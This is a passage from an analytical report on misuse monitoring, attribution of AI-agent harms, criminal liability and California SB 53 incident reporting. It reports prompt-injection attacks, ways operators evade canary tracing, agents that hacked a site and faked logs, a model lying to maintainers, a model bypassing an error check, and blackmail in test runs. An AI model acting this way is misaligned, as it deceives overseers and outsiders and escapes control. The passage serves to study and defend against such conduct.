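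Suppose the million tasks arrive in 200,000 groups of five, ten of the groups are harmful, and the reviewer recognises half of those ten. If 0.3% of the harmless groups still cause a false alarm, there are five true alarms and about 600 false ones. About one alarm in 120 is then true, compared with about one in 3,000 before. The recognition rate of one half is a guess, and the calculation assumes that somebody knows which tasks belong together.

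### Monitors that judge the whole sequence

Researchers have begun to test monitors that check more than one message at a time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 agent transcripts for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and in others a prompt injection redirects an innocent user's agent. The researchers then compared monitoring the content of the conversation with monitoring the agent's actions.

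They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless transcripts, they also checked whether the first alarm came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split requests | AUC, prompt injection | Timely first alarm, split requests | Timely first alarm, prompt injection |
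|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | None within the limit |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |

The monitor that looked for intent did best on split requests and was useless against prompt injection, probably because the harmless injection transcripts also contain the attacker's text, which the agent ignores. A monitor that reacts to sinister words can't distinguish these transcripts from harmful ones unless it also checks whether the agent obeyed.

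This is the best evidence here for action-based monitoring when the operator is innocent. It doesn't directly test plans that originate with an AI, because the harmful aim always comes from a user or a third party. A single model also wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the results of their actions. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show that a monitor could withstand a deliberate adversary. The timing results are poor for split requests too, mostly because the monitors raised the alarm before the agent had done anything harmful.

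*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that follows each user across separate conversations. The paper argues that a monitor should track what users have obtained rather than their intent, which is easy to disguise because users choose what they write. Experts first list the components of a known type of attack. A language model then reads the assistant's output from each session and records which components it contains. The system keeps a running list for each user and raises an alarm when the list covers enough of any one attack.

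On a balanced set of 336 user histories, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. A third detector, which picked out the most suspicious messages from all sessions and judged them together, caught 72.0%. The published rates are consistent with 168 harmful histories, which would mean Magnet caught about five more attacks than the third detector. Most of the improvement seems to come from looking across sessions rather than from Magnet's specific method.

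The same arithmetic implies that Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. Some of the 168 were failed attacks, which are harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary chats, so the rate in normal use might be lower. At 3.6%, a service with a million honest users would wrongly flag about 36,000 of them. Magnet also covers only attacks that experts have described in advance, and the test covered just two. An agent's own plan might not resemble any attack that experts have described.

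Isak and Dressman suggest that a monitor could be extended to track the state a user has reached over weeks of conversation, rather than what the user has accumulated the means to do. This could help with persuaded users by revealing a growing delusion, but they haven't tested it. OpenAI already combines safety signals across conversations in cases of possible violence or self-harm, though it describes the aim as recognising signs of the user's harmful intent. A system for persuaded users would also have to examine the chatbot's messages.

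A harmful plan may also involve several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for hacking that compares conversations from different users. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the worst examples together. That last step is rare, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

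With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, this monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with a similar false-alarm rate caught 75%. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, this monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that defences that keep a history are promising.

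The improvement is useful, but it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The illustration above had 20,000 harmless tasks for every harmful one, far more than the hardest of these tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a monitor would interrupt 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. A company could use such a monitor to choose which conversations to review more closely, but it would be a poor basis for banning people automatically.

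### How far action-based checks escape the problem

If action-based checks work wherever a plan came from, developers could stop worrying about whether a person or a model is to blame. Pramod and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor should look for dangerous behaviour by the agent, whoever or whatever caused it. Their results on prompt injection support this view, as do the AISI network alert and the case for screening DNA orders.

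The argument holds where the action is recognisably dangerous. It doesn't help much when a plan consists of harmless-looking parts, because an action-based check finds nothing until someone puts the parts together. Intent can be useful evidence in such cases. An ordinary hall booking looks suspicious if an operator has told the agent to cheat investors, or if the agent has written in its chain of thought that the workers mustn't learn what the company is for. Such evidence is worth using even though it is sometimes missing. Isak and Dressman also want to keep intent as a separate signal alongside capability.

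Putting the parts together reduces users' privacy. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They found that, with most of the models they used as monitors, even their action-based monitors raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases where the agent had refused the harmful request straight away. A monitor that compares accounts reduces privacy further, since it may flag one user's conversation for review because it resembles a stranger's.

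Privacy promises can also leave a monitor without the records it needs. OpenAI promises some customers that it will keep none of their data, so it can't always explain why it stopped a task. Some requests from other companies' software also arrive with nothing to link them, so OpenAI checks each one but can't join them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

The hardest problem in detecting plans that involve people is that no single company has all the records. In the pyramid scheme, the AI company has the instruction and the agent's reasoning, Fiverr has the job descriptions, a bank sees the joining fees and a government office has the registration form. Each could run an excellent monitor and still see only one or two of the five tasks. Casper and Mindermann observe that tools for monitoring agents mostly work inside individual systems, although common standards for recording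 what agents do are starting to appear.

Misuse that is split into small tasks is much easier to detect when all the tasks pass through one company. In 2025 Anthropic uncovered a hacking campaign against about thirty targets, in which the attackers had divided the work into small tasks for Anthropic's coding agent. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. If the attackers had paid freelancers on three different websites to do half of those tasks, Anthropic would have had evidence from only the other half.

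Sharing records between companies would help, but it would also create a detailed account of what many innocent people buy, write and do for a living. It seems more realistic to let a company that already has good reason for suspicion ask others about a particular agent or payment. That requires a way to recognise the same agent on different sites. Casper and Mindermann report that practice is converging most on agent identity credentials, though compliance is uneven.

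### What a ban achieves when the model is the source

A ban separates a person from a tool, which is the right response if the plan came from the person. The separation doesn't always last, as the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows, so OpenAI tries to find and close a banned user's other accounts.

If the model is the source of the problem, banning the customer stops the agent running on that account, which may be urgent. But the same model keeps running for every other customer, with the same tendencies. Closing one customer's account would not have made Mythos 5 any less likely to attack outsiders in AISI's simulations. Banning a user whom the model has persuaded ends the conversation, but the user may still hold the belief. Someone who already thinks that powerful enemies are trying to separate them from the chatbot may take the ban as proof.

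Bans may also discourage the people best placed to notice a problem from reporting it. An honest operator who finds that an agent has been hiring strangers or lying to them has a good reason to tell the developer, unless doing so would probably get the operator's account banned.

For a model, the equivalent of a ban is stopping or changing the model everywhere. AISI did something similar when it stopped every test run, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. Such measures are far more disruptive than closing an account, and a company will be reluctant to take them over a single complaint that might turn out to be about a dishonest customer.

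OpenAI reviews appeals from banned users. An operator who says "the agent did it" may be telling the truth, but a fraudster would say the same, so the reviewer needs records to tell the two apart.

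## Finding out where a plan came from and who answers for it

Attribution means establishing which person or system a plan came from. When an AI agent has done harm, there are four possible explanations. A malicious operator may have ordered it. The agent may have chosen the harmful aim or means itself. A third party may have redirected the agent by prompt injection. Or an operator who ordered the harm may be blaming the AI, in which case an investigator can't rely on any records the operator hands over.

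Four kinds of evidence help to separate these explanations. The table sets out what an investigator would expect to find in each case.

| Explanation | Log of instructions | Where the harmful idea first appears | The agent's recorded reasoning | Running the same instruction again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious operator | Usually a harmful request | In the operator's messages | Refers to what the operator wants | The harm depends on the request |
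| The agent's own choice | Only harmless requests | In the agent's reasoning or actions | The plan grows out of the task | The harm recurs in some runs |
| Prompt injection | Only harmless requests | In something the agent read | May refer to the outside text | The harm stops without the outside text |
| Operator falsely blames the AI | The request is missing, altered or disguised | Seemingly with the agent | May contradict the operator, if it survives | The harm rarely recurs from the instructions the operator supplies |

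A false accusation against the AI is hardest to tell from a true one, because a careful liar will try to supply the records a misbehaving agent would have left.

### Finding the account behind an agent

An investigator has to find the account the agent runs on before examining any of this evidence. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face noticed the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately found odd activity in one of its own tests. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic.

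One proposed method traces an agent to the account behind it. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal called a canary into something the agent is about to read, and notes the time. It then asks each AI company to search its logs for the canary within a few moments of that time. If a company finds the canary, it can identify the session and the account. Each company searches its own logs, so the police don't see anyone else's conversations.

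The simplest canary is an invented reference number in a message to the agent. In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, the search recovered every reference number placed in a conversation. A malicious operator can defeat this by having software reword everything before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning rather than exact wording, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a habit of speech. The investigator secretly picks a few such properties from a longer list, and the company reports a match if it detects enough of them. An operator who removes these properties also loses information the agent needs for its work.

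The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, on web pages and on an agent doing hacking exercises. The table gives their results with five hidden properties. In the targeted attack, the operator knows the whole list of possible properties and rewrites any that appear.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
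|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Conversations are the closest match to the case of an agent that hires or deceives people, and a well-informed operator escaped detection in four out of five of them. When the search used nine properties instead of five, it found 84.7% of conversations even after targeted rewriting. That rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them.

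Even a 1.5% rate of false matches would flag about 150 innocent conversations if 10,000 were active at the relevant moment. A stricter rule, requiring six of the nine properties, found 79% of marked conversations and would flag about 20 innocent ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore intend the result as a ranked list for staff to review. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

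The method doesn't work if the operator runs the model on their own computers. It also normally needs the agent to still be active, since someone has to give it the canary. But the researchers count any sufficiently long and unusual text the agent has read as a simple canary. So a message that a hired worker sent the agent last week might be enough to find the account, if the company still has the log and the operator didn't reword the message.

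Even a perfect match identifies only an account. Its owner may have ordered the harm, or may be as surprised as anyone.

### What the log can settle

Once investigators have the account, they can mostly settle where the plan came from if the operator's messages plainly request a fraud. Finding no such request is much weaker evidence, because the log may be incomplete or someone may have altered it.

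*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The mail server has a record of one such email, but the permissions server has no record of an approval. If evidence the claim depends on is missing, an auditor should treat the claim as undecidable. Agents make this problem worse because their actions may leave no trace outside their own logs, and they often record their own approvals.

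An agent can also tamper with the evidence. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack highlighted attempts to spoof or alter transcripts. A company can guard against this by regularly storing a digital fingerprint of each record somewhere the agent can't reach, so that later changes can be detected. The fingerprint won't reveal anything the agent changed before the company took it. A comparison in *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that ordinary tools for monitoring agents provide neither this protection nor a way to assign responsibility.

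The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected and how the material it retrieved influenced its decisions. These logs would help investigators tell whether the agent made a choice itself or was steered by a prompt injection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that investigators need to know how much autonomy the agent had, since an operator who approved every step knew more than one who let it run overnight. Keeping all these records is expensive and conflicts with the data-protection principle that companies should store as little personal information as possible.

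### Where the idea first appears

With a full log, an investigator can work backwards from the harm. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains a hidden instruction, and the agent does the job but also registers an attacker's access key and later wipes its own memory. The paper's system starts from a suspicious action, here the wiped memory. It compares each step with what the user's request would reasonably require, links the steps that don't fit, and follows them back to the download page.

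In logs that mixed successful injections with 1,800 ordinary requests, the system correctly identified the injection's entry point 94% of the time. The test assumed that nobody had altered the logs. It also apparently included no agents that had misbehaved without an injection, so it doesn't show how well the method distinguishes a hijacked agent from a misaligned one.

Two related methods suggest how to make that distinction. *AttnTrace* (2025) identifies the passages that most influenced an action, and the researchers then checked whether the attack still worked without them. *AttriGuard* (2026) offers a more useful test for cases where the outside text is innocent: whether the user's task would still justify the action if that text could supply facts but not direct the agent. Suppose an agent researching business ideas reads an encyclopedia article on pyramid schemes and then sets one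 up. The idea first appears in the article, but the agent chose to act on it without any instruction from the article to do so.

A plan can also appear to start with the agent when it began with someone else's instruction. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes simulations in which most agents that complied with a hidden instruction worked out the harmful action themselves. An investigator who looked only for the first mention of the harm would have blamed the agent. A human operator can exploit this by describing a problem and leaving the agent to think of the crime.

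### Reasoning and repeated runs

The agent's recorded reasoning is often the quickest guide to why it acted, but it isn't always accurate. The blog post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an approach it calls model forensics. Investigators read the reasoning to form a hypothesis, then test it by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have milder explanations. In one, Claude made up search results because it mistook the real ones, which contained fake defamatory claims about Anthropic, for a prompt injection.

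In *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic error check to some code. The code already contained so many errors that the check blocked the model's own work. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. It cheated less when there were fewer errors, as the researchers expected if it was avoiding effort. It never advised anyone else to leave the errors alone, which they expected it to do sometimes if it had misunderstood the task.

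The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew it was doing something the user would object to. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. They concluded that the model was lazy, and found no substantial evidence that it was deliberately acting against the user. They add that it may have recognised that it was being tested.

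Repeated runs can also show that the operator contributed more than they realised. The post cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs. The share fell to 18% when the researchers removed a line telling the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The line didn't ask for blackmail, so the plan still originated with the AI, but most of the blackmail depended on that line.

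A determined investigator could probably find a change that makes almost any bad behaviour disappear, so finding one doesn't prove that the model was merely confused. That explanation should also predict what happens in new tests. In Anthropic's automated investigations, a language model writes the explanations. Anthropic similarly doesn't treat them as established truth, and relies on the measured effects of changing the prompt.

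All this requires saved transcripts, copies of the agent's files and access to the same model. It is harder when the plan involved people, because investigators cannot replay the responses of the freelancer who hesitated or the maintainer who objected. They can simulate these people, but the agent may notice. Outside investigators also depend on the company for access. Redwood Research reports that its agreement with OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

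### Shambaugh's estimate

Scott Shambaugh had no such access when he tried to find out who was behind MJ Rathbun's attack on him. On The Shamblog, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

His best evidence came from the agent's public activity. It worked at regular intervals for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. As with the rapid listings on RentAHuman, this is good evidence that software was acting, but much weaker evidence of who made the decision. The Shamblog concedes that the operator could have started the session with an instruction to retaliate against anyone who got in the way.

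The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit with an operator who wanted to stir up trouble. But the operator stayed anonymous and could have invented the messages they quoted. They said those messages were mostly short, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

The agent's instruction file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. But the agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when that instruction had appeared. If the agent wrote it, part of what looks like the operator's instructions came from the agent. Only the file's history could show who wrote the instruction, and Shambaugh had asked to see that history.

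The AI companies' logs might not have been enough either, because the operator had switched between models from several providers and no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh's percentages are therefore a careful judgement based on limited evidence, and someone who trusted the operator less could reasonably give a lower figure than 75%.

### What a clean log is worth

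If investigators get a complete log and it contains no harmful request, the probability that the agent acted alone depends on how common such agents were to begin with.

Take 1,000 harmful events, and suppose that malicious operators were behind 900 of them. A tenth of those operators, 90, disguised what they wanted and left no harmful request in the log. In the other 100 events the agent acted alone, so there was never a harmful request to find. That makes 190 clean logs, of which 100 belong to agents acting alone:

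100 / (90 + 100) ≈ 53%

Before anyone opened the log, the chance that the agent had acted alone was 10%. A clean log is ten times as likely if the agent acted alone as if the operator was malicious, so finding one multiplies the odds that the agent acted alone by ten and raises the chance to about 53%. This result depends heavily on the starting figure.

| Share of harmful events in which the agent acts alone | Chance that it acted alone, given a clean log |
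|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |

Nobody knows the right starting figure. These numbers are illustrative, and there is no reliable count of harmful events to take one from.

The result also depends on how many malicious operators leave clean logs. If half of them do, the 53% falls to 18%. If only one in fifty does, it rises to 85%. The fall seems more likely, because once a clean log becomes a good defence, more malicious operators will make sure they have one.

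Prompt injection also leaves the operator's instructions clean. Suppose that 85% of events come from malicious operators, 10% from agents acting alone and 5% from injections. If the log of the operator's instructions is clean, there is then a 43% chance that the agent acted alone. Suppose also that searching everything the agent read would find 90% of injected instructions. If investigators do this search and find none, the chance returns to about 53%.

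More evidence can move the figure further. Suppose the chance that the agent acted alone is 53%, and rerunning the operator's harmless instruction then produces the same harm. If that result is four times as likely when the agent acted alone, the chance rises to about 82%, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent.

These differences matter in court. An English civil court generally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal court must be sure of guilt. At 53%, there is still a 47% chance that the operator ordered the harm, which is far too low to convict them but leaves serious doubt about their innocence. Courts are reluctant to decide a case on general statistics, so the quality of the log in the particular case would matter more than a table like this one.

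### People who commit crimes without knowing it

Establishing where a plan came from doesn't settle who is guilty. English criminal law usually requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent. If someone commits a crime through a person who doesn't know what they are doing, the law calls that person an innocent agent and treats them as an instrument. Whoever used them is guilty as if they had done the act themselves.

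Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife did not know the apple was poisoned, and Saunders was guilty of murder.

A mistaken belief can protect someone too. In *R v Cogan and Leak*, Leak led his friend Cogan to believe that Leak's wife had consented to sex, when she hadn't. A jury convicted Cogan, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. (Krook writes incorrectly that Cogan was not charged.) Leak was still guilty, because he had brought the offence about.

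The doctrine works well when the operator is malicious. If a fraudster uses an AI agent to hire a woman to register a company, and she knows nothing about the fraud, she is innocent and the fraudster is guilty, much as if the fraudster had hired her directly.

People persuaded by a chatbot get less protection, because they usually know what they are doing. Jaswant Singh Chail knew that he was going to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen. His chatbot's approval would have mattered legally if it had come from a human. Krook cites *R v Giannetto*, in which the court gave the example of a husband who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and replies "oh goody". Those words can be enough to make him an accessory, someone who helps or encourages a crime. Chail would still have been guilty if a human had encouraged him.

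### The gap when the planner is an AI

The doctrine passes guilt from the person who was used to the person who used them. If an AI planned the crime, the guilt can't pass to the AI, because the law doesn't recognise an AI system as a person with a state of mind. It also can't simply pass to the operator if the operator intended nothing criminal. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for harm by machines whose makers can't predict or control them.

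He asks whether four parties would be criminally liable in each of five scenarios. The pyramid scheme is his example of a misaligned agent.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
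| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents working together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one outcome of the 20 as clear liability, ten as dependent on something such as knowledge or negligence, and nine as no liability. The total of nine seems to require counting "very unlikely" as a no and "unlikely" as a maybe.

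The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine noes are for the AI itself, which the law treats as a tool and doesn't convict. Someone also answers for a crime as long as at least one party is guilty. When a criminal user orders a bank robbery, the user is liable, so it hardly matters that the AI and an unwitting van driver are not.

The problem is different when the user is unknown. Existing law can convict whoever told the agent to commit the crime, but the police have to find that person first. The method that Chocron and colleagues propose could help with this. Krook points out that the hired worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives them a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. He also suggests that the worker might have useful evidence, such as a message in which the agent says it has decided to do something other than what its human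 wanted. But a malicious operator could tell an agent to write such a message.

The gap in criminal responsibility is limited to cases where the operator wanted something lawful, the agent chose criminal means, and none of the workers knew enough to be guilty. Such cases are more likely when many agents are involved, because each agent passes on only part of the plan and the operator's instruction is several steps removed from the crime.

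A related gap is wider than Krook suggests. He considers a user who orders one crime and whose agent commits a worse one. He would hold the user liable for the worse crime if they foresaw that kind of crime as possible. He relies on the 1985 decision in *Chan Wing-siu*, but the UK Supreme Court rejected its approach in *R v Jogee* in 2016. A jury may now infer intent from foresight, but foresight isn't enough by itself. A burglar whose agent hires someone to threaten the householder could therefore be harder to convict of the threat than Krook assumes.

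Even if nobody goes to prison, the members who lost their savings in the pyramid scheme may be able to sue the operator for negligence or for the return of their money. Similarly, an employer whose salesman turns to fraud may be innocent of the crime and still have to pay for it. The pyramid scheme differs from these older cases because software took the place of the salesman, who would normally go to prison.

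### Who should be liable

Punishing the AI wouldn't fill the gap. Krook points out that if a court punished one copy of an agent, the user could start another, while punishing the whole model would affect copies that had done nothing wrong. He looks instead at the user, the worker and the developer.

Recklessness seems the most promising basis for holding users responsible. A reckless person knows of an unreasonable risk and takes it anyway. That could cover someone who types "make me lots of money, and don't tell me how" into an agent with a bank account, or who learns that their agent is harassing people and leaves it running. It wouldn't cover a user who gave a sensible instruction to a product with a good safety record. That user has done nothing blameworthy, so some of the gap would remain.

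Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so the prosecution wouldn't have to prove intent or carelessness. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who under the Animals Act 1971 must pay for the damage it does even if they were careful. But that is a rule about compensation, and convicting someone of a crime on the same basis is much harsher. The comparison is also of little help with a new kind of misbehaviour, since Krook accepts that a user may not know their agent is dangerous until it has done something dangerous.

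He also suggests making it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. This is fairer because it requires a guilty state of mind, but he notes that it could also apply to people who bypass safeguards for research. It wouldn't help in the misaligned-agent scenario, where the user didn't bypass any safeguards.

Strict liability for workers is the weakest of his proposals. The innocent-agent doctrine protects the woman who registers the company because she had no way of knowing what it was for. Strict liability would remove that protection and convict her for filing a form for a small fee. It would do little to deter later crimes, because other workers would know no more than she did. Workers also couldn't avoid the risk by refusing to work for AI agents, since they may not be able to tell from a marketplace listing whether a person or a program posted it.

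When Krook discusses workers in detail, he describes a milder duty, which is to take reasonable care. Under it, a worker who accepts a huge transfer of money from an agent without asking questions would be negligent. This duty is easier to defend because the warning sign is in the job itself. It would be better still if it applied whoever the client was.

Existing law covers many of the workers who deserve blame. To be guilty of helping with a crime, a person must know its essential facts, but under the rule on wilful blindness, a court can treat someone as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. The man who runs the pyramid scheme's meetings might be innocent in the first week but guilty by the third, if he has guessed how members get paid and has stopped asking so that nobody can tell him. The rule wouldn't apply to the woman with the form, because she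 never suspected anything.

This also limits how large a crime an agent could organise using only innocent people. Some jobs, such as training a robber to use a gun or keeping a fraudulent set of books, reveal a lot to whoever does them. But an agent can divide many other jobs until no worker has any reason for suspicion, and then none of them is wilfully blind.

That leaves the developer, which can best prevent a repeat because it can change the model for everyone. Holding it responsible can be difficult because there may be no employee who intended or foresaw the crime. Krook points to an Australian approach called systems intentionality, in which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A company that released an agent with hardly any testing could then count as reckless, even if every employee thought someone else was responsible for testing.

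A developer could also be liable for negligence, but only if the harm was foreseeable. Developers can argue that nobody could have predicted what an autonomous agent would do, but each published incident weakens that argument. After AISI's report on Mythos 5, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen that a hacking agent might deceive an outsider. A developer could also defend itself by showing that it followed accepted professional practice, which gives the industry some influence over its own legal standard. If a user broke through good safeguards, the developer could argue that the user's act caused the harm.

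Krook would hold developers strictly liable only for systemic risks, which threaten whole societies or their infrastructure. He compares this to the rules for companies that handle dangerous chemicals. There is a reasonable case for it, since a developer can test its product, insure against accidents and raise its prices, none of which a freelancer can do. But a pyramid scheme with a few hundred victims isn't a systemic risk, so the rule wouldn't cover his main example. Extending it to every crime an agent commits would make a careful developer as guilty as a careless one. Making the developer pay compensation would be easier to justify than convicting it.

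Each of these rules would also affect the evidence. If users are liable for what they ask and developers for what their models choose, an operator gains by blaming the AI and a developer gains by finding a harmful request. The developer usually holds the log, which would be the main evidence in a case where the developer might be the defendant. Courts could discourage losing or editing records by drawing conclusions against whichever side should have kept them and didn't.

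## How incident reports and laws would classify these cases

Most harm done by AI agents will never reach a court, so an incident report may be the only official record. A company has to file one only if the event fits a category such as "critical safety incident" or "serious incident", and the category determines how soon the report is due and who receives it. How the company classifies the event also affects what it fixes. If it records a fraud as misuse, it will probably close the customer's account, but recording the same fraud as misalignment gives it a reason to change the model.

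### California's definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

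The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

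A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
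- evading the control of its developer or user
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

Theft here includes theft by false pretense, so a large enough investment fraud could qualify.

The condition about oversight in these definitions draws a distinction similar to the one between misuse and misalignment, although the definitions don't use those words. The part about theft probably applies if a thief gives an agent a single instruction to steal $2 billion and then leaves it unsupervised, but it doesn't apply if the thief supervises every step.

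A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. The reporting rules don't require anyone to fix the problem, although a developer of that size must publish its procedure for responding to incidents and follow it.

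### Does a hired worker count as human oversight?

If the pyramid scheme in Krook's example grew until its members had lost more than $1 billion, many people would have worked on it, including the woman who registered the company and the man who ran the meetings. The developer could argue that their work was human intervention and that the scheme was therefore not a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful", and no court appears to have ruled on it, but the developer's argument is weak. To oversee or supervise something, a person has to know what is happening and be able to correct it. The woman with the form knew about only one small job, and she intervened only in the sense that her work helped the scheme. The developer's reading would also have the strange result that the law covers an agent that steals the money using only software but not one that deceives a hundred people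 into helping. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

Gatekeepers are harder to classify, because a maintainer who reads and approves an agent's code exercises judgement over part of what the agent is doing. But if the agent lied about who wrote the code and why, the maintainer reviewed the code without supervising the attack it belongs to. Users persuaded by a chatbot are harder still, because they know what they are about to do and could stop. A court might treat their decision to go ahead as meaningful intervention, even if the chatbot invented every reason for it.

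The part of the definition about evading control may matter more in such cases, because it doesn't require a lack of human oversight. An agent that hides from its operator that it has hired people is arguably evading the user's control, regardless of what the workers know.

### Deceiving someone other than the developer

SB 53's deception category covers only deception of the developer, so an agent that lies to a freelancer, a maintainer or its own user falls outside it. The omission looks deliberate, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of the "developer or user".

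In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 lied to the maintainers of a software project, and Anthropic, which developed the model, was not running the test. The incident therefore doesn't fit the category. A lie to an outsider might count if it also helped deceive the developer. For example, an agent might trick a freelancer into renting a server to hide what it was running from the developer.

Even when an agent deceives its developer, the developer may not have to report it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies each condition to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but they doubt that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and did limited financial harm. On 10 August a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack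 "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is further evidence that they deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether the attack met the catastrophic risk condition.

California's AI law makes an exception only for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply.

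Their more basic objection to the category is that a company can't know whether a report is due until it has established whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk has increased, which are questions a report is supposed to help answer.

### What the injury threshold leaves out

The other three categories require actual harm, partly as a compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that amendments responding to the bill's opponents limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

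This excludes near misses. Even if the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code, that would probably not have been reportable without an injury. The attack on Scott Shambaugh's reputation is also excluded because it injured nobody physically.

Most frauds also fall far short of $1 billion in losses. If 300 people each lost $5,000 in the pyramid scheme, the total would be $1.5 million. It would take more than 200,000 such victims to pass $1 billion.

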